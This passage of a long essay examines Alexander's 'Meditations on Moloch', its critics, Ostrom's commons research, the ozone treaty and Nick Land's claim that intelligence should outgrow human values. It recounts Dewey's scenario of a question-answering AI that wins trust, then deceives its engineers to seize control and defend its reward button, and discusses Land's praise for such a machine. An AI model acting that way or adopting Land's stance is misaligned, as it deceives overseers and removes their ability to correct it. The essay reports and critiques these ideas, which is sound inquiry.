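The blogger who answered Alexander's essay example by example thinks that people can escape most traps with only a pinch of concern for others. His figure of 95% selfishness was not enough to make a fish farmer buy a filter, but it would be enough for other things. Suppose an act costs someone *c* and brings everybody else a total benefit of *B*, and he counts other people's gains at a fraction *a* of his own. He will do it if:

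*aB* > *c*

If *a* is 0.05, the others have to gain more than twenty times what the farmer gives up. The filter fails this test because it brings the neighbours only about three dollars for each dollar he gives up, but a phone call to report a hidden waste pipe could easily pass. The blogger's own solution for the lake is an all-or-nothing contract that a court enforces. Self-interest then keeps the filters running, and the farmers need public spirit mainly for efforts like the phone call, such as arranging the meeting and keeping the court honest.

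Many people are less selfish than he assumes. In 2013 the economists Menusch Khadjavi and Andreas Lange published an experiment in which inmates of a German women's prison and a group of students played the prisoner's dilemma once, for small rewards. When both players chose at the same time, 56% of the prisoners and 37% of the students cooperated. That contradicts the textbook prediction that nobody will, but even at the prisoners' rate, both players would cooperate in only about three pairs in ten.

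Selection removes unselfishness where it makes competitors lose their place. A diner who tips well doesn't lose his seat to a meaner diner. But a garment maker with a 2% profit margin who lets higher wages raise his costs by 5% is losing money, and he will eventually lose his factory to someone who pays less. How many industries are like that is an empirical question, and the blogger's own references include evidence on both sides. The economist David Wheeler found in 2001 that city air had improved in China, Mexico and Brazil while they were attracting a lot of foreign investment, so they were apparently not competing by letting factories pollute. William Olney found in 2013 that countries seem to undercut one another on protection for workers.

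### How rare perfect competition is

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) that pessimists picture the world as one perfectly competitive market. In such a market, many sellers offer identical goods to fully informed buyers, firms enter and leave freely, and transport is free. The price falls to the cost of making one more unit, and a seller who spends anything on a value that buyers won't pay for goes out of business. In a sequel, *Perfect Competition*, he agrees that this would destroy every value that doesn't help sellers compete. But if even one of the conditions fails, the price can stay above cost, which leaves the seller some freedom to spend on other values.

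Mowshowitz then goes through Alexander's fourteen examples and finds that people partly escape most of the traps. Local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike. Scientists have worked together to expose bad statistics. The United States spent years complaining that its allies' armies were too small, which would be unlikely in an all-out arms race. These examples are a fair answer to anyone who thinks the worst has already happened, but a weaker one to Alexander, who also thinks people live in unusually good times and doubts that this will last.

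Some markets are harsher than the textbook model. Mowshowitz's examples are ride-hailing and, at times, airlines, where too many firms pay heavily to enter in the hope of later profits, and leaving is expensive. His further claim that wages would fall to bare subsistence in a world of nothing but perfect competition doesn't follow. Perfect competition removes profits, but wages fall that far only if there are too many workers, as there would be if they could copy themselves like Hanson's ems.

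His more original point is that ruthlessness can destroy itself. Where competition is so intense that nobody can plan beyond next month, people stop training successors, repairing equipment and raising children. When a shock comes, the organisation or kingdom collapses and others with more reserves replace it. This protects values only if shocks keep coming and governments let failing organisations fail, and it is brutal for the people inside them.

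*Moloch*, a LessWrong post about Alexander's essay, raises the question of whether competition that serves human values requires competitors to reach a minimum on every value, or lets them make up for neglecting one by excelling at another. A politician might need both substance and showmanship, or might win on showmanship alone. Alexander's coffee plantation has to satisfy both buyers and pickers until robots replace the pickers, after which it only has to produce good coffee.

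### Slack and the eyeless animals

Alexander later qualified his view of competition. In *Studies On Slack* (2020), he argues that the strongest competitors often develop where competition is weak. He imagines a planet of eyeless animals that need three new body parts to see. Each part makes an animal eat 1% more, and none is useful until the animal has all three. If the fittest animal always wins, one with only the first part always loses to its eyeless neighbours, so eyes never evolve.

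A standard formula from population genetics shows how much difference isolation could make. If a gene reduces its bearer's success by a fraction *c*, the chance that a single copy will take over a population of *N* animals by luck is roughly:

(e^(2*c*) − 1) / (e^(2*Nc*) − 1)

If the first eye part lowers fitness by 1%, its chance of spreading through the whole population is about 1.2% in a valley of 50 animals and about one in 24 billion in a population of 1,000. Twenty isolated valleys hold as many animals as the large population but give the first eye part a far better chance. Once one valley has produced complete eyes, competition helps, because sighted animals spread into the other valleys. Alexander concludes that development needs both some competition and some slack.

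He finds the same pattern in industry. After the Second World War, Japanese tariffs protected Toyota while it worked out better ways of making cars. America's tariffs were low enough for those cars to reach American buyers, and American firms eventually had to copy the methods. Bell Labs invented the transistor. AT&T's telephone monopoly supported the lab, so it could wait years for research to produce results.

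A commenter objects that slack is easy to provide but rarely leads to improvement by itself. Genes can change in hundreds of thousands of ways, so animals that are merely free to vary will almost never evolve an eye, and a protected car company will usually go on making bad cars. The commenter thinks Bell Labs succeeded largely because it aimed its research at the needs of its business. This is a strong objection to slack as a recipe for progress, but it is weaker against the more modest point that a competitor who sacrifices everything for this year's result may lose to one who kept something in reserve. Alexander's 2014 forecast needs sacrifice to be an advantage again and again, and here it isn't. However, this kind of slack protects only what eventually helps a competitor, such as an engineer's time to experiment, and may do nothing for a poet.

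### Ostrom's villages

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) compares communities that shared a pasture, forest, fishery or water supply. The long-lasting successes included mountain pastures in Switzerland, village forests in Japan, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines, some many centuries old. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule of 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. Everyone could count a neighbour's cows, and the official who fined offenders kept half of each fine. Ostrom also studied failures, such as overcrowded fisheries on the Turkish coast.

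She found no single set of rules behind the successes, so she proposed eight broader design principles. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tested them on 77 separate cases drawn from 91 later studies, and split three of the principles in two. In the table, a case fits a principle if the community followed it and managed its resource well, or didn't follow it and failed. The totals differ because many studies didn't report on every principle.

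| Principle | Cases that fit | Cases that don't |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 53 | 10 |
| 1b. The resource has clear boundaries | 29 | 13 |
| 2a. The rules suit local conditions | 25 | 5 |
| 2b. Members' benefits match what they put in | 20 | 2 |
| 3. Most users can help change the rules | 36 | 13 |
| 4a. Somebody monitors the users and the resource | 50 | 13 |
| 4b. The monitors are users or answer to them | 35 | 3 |
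| 5. Penalties start small and grow | 25 | 11 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes cheaply and nearby | 32 | 10 |
| 7. The state lets users make their own rules | 35 | 16 |
| 8. Small groups work within larger ones | 34 | 17 |

The clearest result is that communities usually succeeded when their monitors were users of the shared resource or answered to those users. Of the 28 communities with monitors like this, 27 succeeded, compared with two of the ten without such monitors. Monitoring can also take little effort. In one Peruvian irrigation system that Cox and colleagues describe, farmers water one section of land at a time, so everyone can see who takes what.

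These are associations, and in some the causation may be reversed. A study of 95 community forests in India found that forests with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hire guards once a forest is already in trouble. Cox and colleagues also relied on each study's own account of success, and they worked at Indiana University, where Ostrom taught. Even so, the results make it hard to maintain that people sharing a resource need either government control or private ownership. Nor does everyone have to be honest, since two of the eight principles are about noticing and punishing cheats.

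The first principle, clear membership, also has drawbacks. It requires keeping other people out, sometimes by force, and it can't be applied to the atmosphere, because no village can stop others from using it.

### The ozone treaty

Governments have nevertheless protected part of the atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs, and they later agreed to a near-total ban. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover around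 2066.

The incentives were much better than on Alexander's lake. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that controls on CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and prevent more than a trillion dollars' worth of harm, mostly skin cancer deaths, even if no other country joined. The United States was therefore like a fish farmer who owns more than 300 of the thousand farms and gains by filtering even if no one else does. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support limits as it developed substitutes.

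The Montreal Protocol also gave other countries reasons to join. Members agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed outside, so each new member made staying out more expensive. The treaty took effect once eleven countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no small country could demand concessions by threatening to block it. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay for the change.

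No world government had to enforce any of this. But a treaty on fossil fuels would lack several of these advantages, because far more of the economy depends on fossil fuels and a country that cuts its emissions alone gets a much smaller share of the benefit.

### From cells to societies

Cooperation also arises among creatures that can't sign anything. In the population model that Wilberg identifies with Moloch, cooperators die out because partners meet at random. The biologist William Hamilton worked out in 1964 what happens when they don't. Helping spreads if:

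*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the loss to the helper and *b* is the benefit to the one it helps. The term *r* measures how much more likely than chance the two are to share the trait for helping. If partners meet at random, *r* is zero and no benefit is large enough. Nearly all the cells in a human body descend from one fertilised egg and carry the same genes, so *r* is close to one. A heart cell leaves no descendants outside the body, but its work helps eggs or sperm carry copies of its genes into the next generation.

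*Studies On Slack* describes this as selection on two layers. Cells compete inside a body, and bodies compete with one another. Bodies whose genes keep their cells from competing leave more offspring, and over time this has produced immune systems that kill rogue cells, genetic programs that make damaged cells destroy themselves, and limits on how often a cell can divide. Foxes have no such outer layer. If a fox raises fewer cubs to avoid a famine, the cubs of other foxes outnumber its own.

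Alexander extends the idea to firms and countries, whose rules restrain their members and which fail if the rules are bad. He is less hopeful about selection between groups of animals, and mentions an experiment in which selecting insect colonies for small size produced cannibals. Michael Wade's 1976 report on these flour beetles is more encouraging. Beetles in some colonies did eat more of their young, but those in others matured more slowly or laid fewer eggs. However, an experimenter chose which colonies continued, which doesn't happen in the wild.

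Alexander had told the same history as a fable in *The Goddess of Everything Else* (2015). The Goddess of Cancer orders all living things to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. Her rival shows them, without ever asking them to stop, that they will multiply faster if they join together, so cells form bodies, animals form packs and hives, and tribes form civilizations. After each step the first goddess wins some of them back, as tumours, thieves or warring armies. The story is much more hopeful than "Meditations on Moloch", but each new union that helps its members often harms those outside it. A reader points out that the fable moves from peace within tribes to peace among all humans without ever making peace between species.

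Real cancer shows the limits of this kind of cooperation. Selection inside the body favours a cell whose mutations let it divide freely, because it leaves more descendants than its neighbours. In *The Accidental Tumor*, Zimmer (2004) counts tumours among the most intricate things in nature. Cancer causes about one human death in six. Most cases come late in life, when a better defence would hardly increase the number of a person's children, so selection between bodies has done little to prevent them.

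Usually, though, the tumour dies with its host, and the next generation starts again from a single cell with its defences intact. Those defences can also improve. Elephants have roughly a hundred times as many cells as people but don't die of cancer more often, and they carry about twenty copies of a tumour-suppressing gene, while people have one. One exception is a facial cancer of Tasmanian devils, which spreads when they bite each other. It has long outlived the animal it began in and has killed most of the devils in many areas.

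Bodies evolved good rules because countless bodies with bad rules died and others took their place. Nations and companies can learn from failed rivals in a similar way, but there is only one human civilization. If competition inside it went fatally wrong, no other civilization could carry on with better rules.

### What technology could take away

Alexander could accept nearly all of this evidence and still expect competition to destroy what people value. Villages manage their pastures because the same families stay there and can see how many cows each one grazes. The ozone treaty was easier to reach because few companies made CFCs and a substitute was feasible. A firm has slack only until its rivals catch up. New technology could change any of these conditions, for instance by letting thousands of small laboratories make something dangerous that once required a large factory.

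Some resources that people had used for a long time without ruining them have come under strain when conditions changed. Cox and colleagues sometimes counted the same community as two cases, often because it had managed its resource well in the past but was now struggling with something new, such as a timber market. People fished the cod off Newfoundland for more than four centuries with boats that couldn't catch enough to ruin the stock. Factory trawlers arrived in the 1950s, the catch reached about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, and Canada closed the fishery in 1992.

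Technology has also strengthened the restraints. In 2018 scientists reported that the air contained more of one banned CFC than it would have if everyone were obeying the treaty. Other researchers traced much of the excess to eastern China, where the authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Villagers watching their neighbours could not have detected emissions from another continent. Cod and CFCs are only two cases, and nobody has shown whether new tools generally help cheats or inspectors more.

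Neither case involved competitors that could copy themselves in minutes or outthink the people who inspect them. Alexander's critics treat such competitors as an exception. The blogger who thinks the problem is overrated says he has no answer yet to the dangers of ems (emulated human minds) and a hostile superintelligence, and Mowshowitz says that humanity's record of holding out wouldn't help it against an AI that can outdo people at everything.

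## The reply to Nick Land: does intelligence bring its own values?

Nick Land thinks competition ultimately leads to competitors that can copy themselves or outthink people. On Xenosystems, his blog in the 2010s, he argued that competition created intelligence, that intelligence will eventually pursue only more of itself, and that people shouldn't try to prevent this. This argument doesn't require capital to be an invader from the future, and it is more careful than his horror imagery suggests.

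### Land's argument in steps

Land spread the argument over several short posts, chiefly "Hell-Baked", "Against Orthogonality", "Will-to-Think" and "Pythia Unbound". Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection made everything people value, including their intelligence and their morals, by killing off the alternatives.
2. Nature produces final goals only by exaggerating means, so that creatures come to want for its own sake something that once merely helped them.
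3. Some means help with almost any goal, and the most useful of these is greater intelligence.
4. A mind that improves itself will therefore outcompete one tied to a goal that somebody else gave it.
5. People who refuse to let greater intelligence revise their values are choosing to stay stupid, and they will lose to those who accept.

Conclusion: people should side with intelligence, even if it abandons what they value now.

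"Hell-Baked" covers the first step. Land accepts the label of social Darwinist, meaning that humans can't get outside Darwinian processes, and he writes that "everything of value has been built in Hell". Eyes and brains exist because countless animals with worse ones died. He also makes the much bigger claim that any relief from selection leads to decline. Surgeons learned a great deal from wars, but hospitals have kept and improved those skills in peacetime. People can also reject bad ideas before anyone dies from them. An engineer can test bridges on a computer and discard a hundred bad designs without putting anyone at risk.

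The next two steps come from "Against Orthogonality". The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any goal gives an AI reason to protect itself, gather resources, use them efficiently and find new methods. Land thinks these drives are the only real purposes. The blogger Pollack quotes Land's reason in *Of Machines and Monkeys*: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." He means that final goals in nature have only ever arisen through the overgrowth of goals that served some other end.

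Pollack finds this plausible, since altruism and loyalty may feel important only because they helped human ancestors leave descendants. But the idea doesn't support Land's conclusion. Parental love, music and a taste for sugar are not on Omohundro's list. If a means to reproduction can grow into a love of music, a means to some engineer's purpose might grow into a love of paperclips. Exaggeration explains how odd final goals arise, but it doesn't show that they later give way to a love of intelligence.

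"Pythia Unbound" starts from a story that the AI researcher Daniel Dewey told the journalist Ross Andersen in 2013. Engineers build a machine that only answers questions, and they press a button to reward it for each right answer. It behaves well and earns their trust. Then it gives them the design for a medicine that is really a tiny factory under its control, and uses the factory to take over the Earth and defend its button against people, asteroids and the expanding sun. Dewey meant this as a warning. Land sides with the machine, and objects only to the idea that such an intelligent machine would stay devoted to a button.

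In another post, "Stupid Monsters", he points out that evolution failed to make people devote themselves to spreading their genes. They understand what sex is for and use contraception anyway. This is good evidence that a designer may fail to make a mind keep its intended goal, and Yudkowsky uses it to argue that alignment is hard. But people who don't devote themselves to spreading their genes don't all pursue self-improvement instead, and many spend the time on friends, gardening or chess.

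### Alexander's two answers

Alexander writes that Land went 99.9% of the way to the truth about the future and then missed the last turn, the orthogonality thesis. He doesn't defend the thesis in "Meditations on Moloch", because he could rely on *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which had argued for it briefly and with some caveats.

Yudkowsky argues for the orthogonality thesis by supposing that aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip they made. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. They would build mines, study metallurgy and try to get better at planning. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason in the same way, and it would also want to become more intelligent, since that would help it make paperclips. So Land's fourth step is wrong to contrast having a fixed goal with improving oneself, because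 a mind can do both.

The orthogonality thesis is a strong reply to anyone who expects a superintelligence to become kind as it becomes wise, but Land thinks it will discard human values, and he is glad. Alexander needs the thesis to defend his own remedy, a Gardener that protects art and love however intelligent it becomes. If Land is right, the Gardener would eventually see those values as relics of its training and drop them.

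Orthogonality implies only that the machine Alexander hopes for is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises writers who defend the claim that any combination of intelligence and motivation is possible, then argue as if the two had almost no connection in practice. Alexander's hope requires a similar jump from what is possible to what would happen in practice, but to an optimistic conclusion. A superintelligence could love music, but it doesn't follow that anybody knows how to build one that does, or that it would win against rivals that don't.

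Alexander also argues against obeying Gnon. Land identifies Gnon with the gods in Rudyard Kipling's poem "The Gods of the Copybook Headings", who enforce old maxims such as "If you don't work you die". Alexander replies that people who work also die. He grants that a society that follows such maxims may last a little longer than its neighbours, but he thinks the forces that reward it today will destroy it just as readily when conditions change.

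Working horses are a good example of what he means. Around 1915 the United States had about 26 million horses and mules. Then tractors and lorries did the work more cheaply, and by 1960 it had about three million, even though the horses worked as hard and as obediently as before. If people survive only because they are useful to a competitive process, they will be safe only until something else is more useful.

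Alexander makes the same point with a story by H. P. Lovecraft, in which a wise man climbs a mountain to meet the gods of Earth, whom a strong enough magician can handle. He finds the Outer Gods instead, and they drag him into the abyss. Alexander thinks that people who want to live by Gnon's rules have made this mistake. They expect a stern judge to reward hard work and good order, but the force behind the rules is Moloch, and obeying it guarantees no reward.

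### Franklin's garden and Hurlock's surrender

Two other neoreactionary positions lie between those of Land, who welcomes Moloch, and Alexander, who hopes to defeat it. In "Capturing Gnon", Warg Franklin names four forces, the "Four Horsemen of Gnon": capitalism, war, evolution and memetics (the competition among ideas to spread). He thinks all four helped to build civilization and each can harm it. For instance, markets made people rich but may one day leave them without an economic role, and ideas may spread because they are catchy rather than true.

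Franklin proposes to tame these forces inside a well-ordered society, even a small one. He would replace the free market in ideas with a "rational theocracy", open sexual competition with patriarchy and eugenics, and politics with a strict military hierarchy. The economy would stay productive but under control. He admits he doesn't know how to bring any of this about.

Alexander's well-known objection is that outsiders would keep competing with the garden. He also makes the less obvious objection that the garden's rulers wouldn't be free to choose its rules. If patriarchy made a society stronger because women spent their lives bearing soldiers and workers, competition would favour patriarchy whatever women wanted. Alexander compares this to evolution's indifference towards caterpillars that wasp larvae eat alive. A garden that ignored such pressures might end up as weak as an anarchist commune,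 and one that gave in to all of them might end up like Sparta. As rivals improved, the garden would have fewer and fewer options between these extremes.

Japan's history suggests that Land is right about the danger, but that it can take a long time to arrive. In the 1630s the Tokugawa rulers shut out most foreigners, and the country stayed nearly closed for over two centuries. In 1853 American warships arrived, and Japan's guns couldn't stop them. Within a few decades the Japanese had abolished the samurai class and built factories and a conscript army. Isolation can protect a society for generations while its rivals are distant or no stronger, but it doesn't stop them from inventing something that can overcome it.

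Hurlock attacked Franklin from the opposite side in "On Capturing Gnon and Naive Rationalism". He belongs to a tradition going back to the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, who observed that nations stumble upon institutions that nobody designed. Hurlock thinks planners are dangerously vain to suppose they can control the forces behind civilization. In his view, people gain some control over those forces only by submitting to them, and resisting will just make life more painful.

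Hurlock has a point about planners, who have often wrecked institutions they didn't understand, as Soviet officials did when they collectivised farms. But "Gnon" lets him treat the laws of nature and the rules of a competition as the same thing, though they call for different responses. Aircraft designers have to work with gravity because nobody can change it, but competitors can sometimes change the rules of a competition, which depend partly on them. Before governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, a refrigerator company that gave up CFCs alone risked losing money. Afterwards, its rivals had to give them up too.

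Hurlock had called it hubris to want to rule the universe. Alexander replies that it is greater hubris to expect the universe to spare people who submit to it. He thinks Franklin's plan fails because it isn't ambitious enough.

### Gandhi's pill

Land's fifth step, that refusing greater intelligence defeats itself, depends on a thought experiment borrowed from his opponents. In the usual version, somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people murdered and can foresee that he would murder them if he took it. Writers on AI risk use the story to explain why a machine would protect its goals from change, even if it could easily rewrite them.

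In "Will-to-Think", Land changes the pill so that it makes Gandhi vastly more intelligent but may also change his values in ways he can't predict or understand until he has taken it. Land calls the desire to take it the will-to-think and asks, "Is there anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing? He argues that only "no" is a consistent answer, because anyone who says "yes" has to use intelligence to defend it. He also says that those who answer "yes" will lose in the long run to those who think more freely. Land wrote the post in reply to a neoreactionary who used the name Nyan, but it is also his fullest answer to objections like Alexander's.

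A simple calculation shows what the new pill would ask of Gandhi. Let *G* be what he would gain, by his present standards, if the pill made him cleverer and left his aims intact. Let *L* be what he would lose if it turned him against them, and *p* the chance that they survive. He should take the pill only if:

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*

If a brilliant enemy of peace would do ten times as much harm as a brilliant Gandhi would do good, *p* has to be above 10/11, or about 91%, for accepting to do more good than harm on average. But Land has said that Gandhi can't predict the change. Gandhi therefore has no good way to estimate *p*, and refusing may be an intelligent choice.

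One reader of Land's essay objected that Gandhi has more than two choices. He could look for a way to become cleverer that is less likely to change his values. He could study ethics first, to better understand what would count as corrupting them. Or he could take the pill in small doses and ask friends he trusts to judge each result, though this isn't entirely safe either. If each of 20 doses had a 2% chance of changing him badly, the total risk would be about 33%. If his friends caught and reversed half of the bad changes, it would still be about 18%. A changed Gandhi might also think his friends were the ones who were confused.

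The better defence of Land is that the pill only dramatises what ordinarily happens when people think hard about ethics. They often change their minds, and few would want to keep the opinions they held at ten. But they usually accept their later opinions because they can see reasons for them. A chemical could change someone's values without their seeing any reason for the change, and the new values might feel just as convincing. So people can trust their own reasoning without trusting everything that might change their values.

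Land also argues that those who hesitate will lose. If Gandhi's enemies swallow the pill at once while he tests small doses, they may defeat him before he finishes. This is probably the strongest reason to take the pill, and it has the same structure as Alexander's traps. Everyone might prefer to go slowly, but each has to risk losing a value or fall behind. Competition leaves only these two options, which gives people a reason to restrain it if they can.

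### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that Yudkowsky co-founded, learned a good deal from Land without accepting his conclusion. In 2024 Taylor proposed the obliqueness thesis: greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values, but it doesn't lead all agents to the same ones. The name continues a geometrical image. If intelligence and goals are at right angles, they can vary independently, whereas Land describes a diagonal along which they rise together. Taylor puts the truth somewhere between the two and compares four claims:

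| Claim | What it says about intelligence and final goals |
|---|---|
| Weak orthogonality | A very intelligent agent could exist with almost any goal |
| Strong orthogonality | One goal is no harder to combine with intelligence than another, apart from the difficulty of the goal itself |
| Diagonality | As intelligence rises, goals converge on a single point |
| Obliqueness | Diagonality and strong orthogonality are both false |

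Taylor's argument against strong orthogonality starts with consistency. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps he has the drink he started with and is three pence poorer. A cleverer man would notice and revise at least one preference, so some sets of preferences don't fit well with high intelligence. But consistency doesn't determine which preferences he ends up with, which counts against Land's view that intelligent minds converge on the same values.

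Another argument is that learning changes the concepts in which people express their goals. If someone wanted to preserve the vital force of living things, and then learned that biologists had found no such force, they would have to decide what to protect instead. They might choose cells, consciousness or ecosystems, and the old goal doesn't determine which. Similarly, paperclips may be a much less natural thing to care about for a mind that thinks in terms of quantum fields than for one that sees the world as people do.

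Taylor also argues that beliefs and values can be hard to separate, because different combinations produce the same behaviour. Suppose Ann and Ben each decide whether to take an umbrella. Ann thinks the chance of rain is 25%, and Ben thinks it is 50%. Both mind carrying an umbrella for nothing by 1 unit, but Ann values staying dry in the rain at 6 and Ben at 2:

- Ann: 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, against 0.75 × 1 = 0.75
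- Ben: 0.50 × 2 = 1.0, against 0.50 × 1 = 0.5

For both of them, the benefit is twice as large as the drawback, so both take the umbrella. They would still act alike after seeing a weather forecast they trusted equally, because it would multiply both people's odds of rain by the same factor. An observer could describe them as differing in both beliefs and desires, or in neither. Taylor therefore thinks it unlikely that a mind has a part called "values" that thinking doesn't change. Taylor considers this argument weaker than the one from consistency, and a designer might still build a machine that stores its goal separately.

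Taylor guesses that the true angle is only about three degrees from Land's diagonal, but admits it is unclear what such a number would measure. On this view, a friendly superintelligence and a paperclip maker would both spend perhaps a million years building computers, capturing the sun's energy and sending probes across the galaxy, and would only later differ about what to do with it all. That seems to understate the disagreement, because two machines with the same plan for the sun could treat the people on Earth very differently in the meantime.

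A commenter told Taylor that the thesis leaves alignment as important as ever, because superintelligences could still end up with very different values. Taylor disagreed, arguing that people have less influence than they imagine and that their values would have to change in translation. If Taylor is right, Alexander can't ask for a Gardener that keeps human values exactly as they are, but he could still ask for one that changes them only in ways people would accept if they understood the reasons.

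### What competition would leave standing

Which goals a mind could have is a separate question from which goals would survive competition. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (lumpenspace, April 2026) rebuilds Land's argument on this distinction. lumpenspace, a pseudonymous admirer of Land, concedes that a brilliant paperclip maker is possible and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality, but argues that among minds that compete and redesign themselves, those that aim directly at greater intelligence will beat those with some other goal.

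lumpenspace describes the other goal as a tax. A paperclip maker has to keep track of what counts as a paperclip each time its picture of physics changes, resist redesigns that would make it more adaptable, and guard its goal against drift. The obvious reply is that it can put off making paperclips and spend almost everything on growth in the meantime. It then behaves just like a rival that loves intelligence for its own sake, and selection has almost nothing to act on.

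How much the tax matters depends on its size and on how long the race lasts. Suppose two rivals start level, and guarding a goal slows one of them by a fraction *c*. After the faster one has doubled *n* times, it is ahead by a factor of:

2^(*cn*)

Growing from a single atom to all the atoms in the galaxy takes only about 226 doublings. If the paperclip maker's goal slowed its growth by 1%, it would end up with about a fifth as much as its rival, or a sixth of the total. If the goal slowed it by 0.01%, it would hold nearly half. So in a peaceful race for resources, a mind could probably keep a goal that slows it only slightly. A small disadvantage might matter much more in a war, because a small lead can let one side destroy the other.

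Selection may not favour intelligence either. Thinking uses energy, and one critic of the post argued that competition removes any intelligence whose advantages don't make up for this. The critic imagined machines just clever enough to copy themselves and spread from star to star, eating everything like locusts. In nature, the larva of a sea squirt swims with the help of a simple brain, then attaches itself to a rock and absorbs most of that brain. Bacteria, which have no brains, contain about 35 times as much carbon as all animals, according to a 2018 estimate by the biologists Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo.

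Defenders of Land replied that intelligence also helps a species obtain energy, and that the most intelligent species on Earth has taken over much of the planet. That is true so far, but it doesn't show that each further increase in intelligence will bring a net advantage. If locusts outcompeted intelligent species, Land would, by his own argument, have to either call the result good or admit that he valued intelligence for some reason other than its success.

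lumpenspace considers lock-in the hardest problem for this argument. A machine with a stupid goal might win early and then suppress every rival. lumpenspace answers that it would still have to think hard to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its own descendants. But this explains only why it would stay intelligent. It could do all that thinking for the sake of paperclips, and it could keep copies of its original goal to check itself against. lumpenspace does say what would count against the argument, including evidence that AI models keep their exact training goals as their understanding changes, or that rivals with narrow goals regularly beat those that pursue intelligence.

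Alexander and Land disagree less here than their quarrel suggests. Both expect unrestrained competition to strip away the things people love, and both think that times of plenty only postpone this. Land writes in "Hell-Baked" that "Malthusian relaxation is the whole of mercy". Alexander could have written that about the time of plenty he calls the dream time, but as a reason to escape competition. Land is more optimistic about what survives, since he expects a growing intelligence, while Alexander fears an economy with nobody conscious in it.

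### Does Alexander refute capital as an intelligence?

He mostly accepts Land's description of where the process leads, but he condemns the outcome that Land welcomes. He never disputes the feedback loop between commerce and machines or the prediction that it will cast people aside. He calls competition a blind, idiotic process, which contradicts Land's claim that capital is an intelligence, but he offers little argument for his view.

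Part of the disagreement is over the word "intelligent". Land applies it to anything that builds and maintains order and corrects itself by its results, which includes markets, immune systems and evolution. Most people also expect an intelligence to look ahead. If capital were an agent whose aim was to grow, it would keep the filters running in Alexander's polluted lake, because the thousand farms then earn $700,000 a month between them instead of nothing. But competition leads the farms to switch the filters off, which defeats even the purpose that Land ascribes to capital. Land could reply that investors will move to a better lake, but this works only while there are other lakes, and it describes selection among businesses rather than foresight.

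Even if Land's description is correct, it doesn't follow that people should welcome the outcome. Land complains that people who say his view would doom humanity are expressing fear rather than making an argument. He is right that a frightening prediction may be true, but people can believe it and still oppose the outcome. Pollack argues that if nature contains no higher purpose, as Land maintains, nothing obliges anyone to adopt the purposes of evolution. Pollack is therefore free to care about happy human societies instead. Land also says that nobody can stand outside Darwinian processes to judge them, but that would rule out his own praise of them as much as Alexander's horror.

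The fact that many different minds would come to want intelligence doesn't by itself make it a better thing to value, though Land's admirers sometimes answer that it does. Almost every mind would want energy too, and few people think that makes energy the highest good. People can also value something just as much after learning that others have no reason to, as parents do with their children.

Taylor also found a problem in Land's own theory. Land admires science because it lets people discover what would fail without failing themselves, and he wants governments to learn the same way, by running as businesses and experimenting. Taylor points out that a government that became good enough at this could foresee what its rivals would try and adopt whatever would work before they did. Nobody could then outcompete it or gain much by leaving, so the selection that Land thinks nothing can escape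 would end.

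## Whether only a single superintelligence could end the traps

A government that nobody could outcompete would resemble the Gardener Alexander hopes for, except that it might not protect anything people love. Near the end of "Meditations on Moloch" he writes that installing a Gardener over the entire universe is "the only way" to keep competition from gradually grinding down human values. He has roughly five premises:

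1. Technology keeps giving competitors new chances to gain by sacrificing something people value.
2. A group that protects its values through local rules or agreements will lose to competitors outside it.
3. Only an agency with no rivals can stay out of the competition.
4. An AI that improves itself fast enough could get so far ahead that it had no rivals.
5. If that AI shared human values, it could keep them safe.

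The word "only" in his conclusion comes from premises 2 and 3. Premises 4 and 5 could both be true while people still had other ways out of the traps. Premise 3 also doesn't mention AI. Any agency without rivals would do, and Bostrom's term for such an agency, "singleton", covers much more than machines.

### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) describes a singleton as able to prevent threats to its own rule and to control the main features of its territory, such as taxes and who gets which land. A world government wouldn't be a singleton if independent space colonies were within its reach.

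A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a machine. Bostrom says it could also be a moral code, with no ruler, if the code spread everywhere and was detailed enough to coordinate what people did. Its followers would treat each other better than they treated everyone else. Once enough people followed it, the rest would gain by joining, much as the ban on trading CFCs with non-members drew countries into the ozone treaty. Bostrom had already written in a 1998 email, "Re: SI: Singleton and programming", that the idea "does not imply a unity of mind". A machine singleton might guarantee security and do little else, so that people hardly noticed it.

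In Bostrom's account, all these arrangements share the ability to solve global coordination problems. Defining a singleton by that ability makes premise 3 more plausible but much less useful to Alexander. It becomes almost true by definition that only a singleton can solve all such problems, but it doesn't follow that people need a machine in charge. They also may not need to solve all the problems at once. The ozone treaty ended one trap, although it has no means of stopping a country that wants to destroy it.

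Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually. People have moved from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations, and he sees a single world order as the next step in that trend. But the trend hasn't been steady. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193, mostly because empires broke up.

### The monarch who has won every competition

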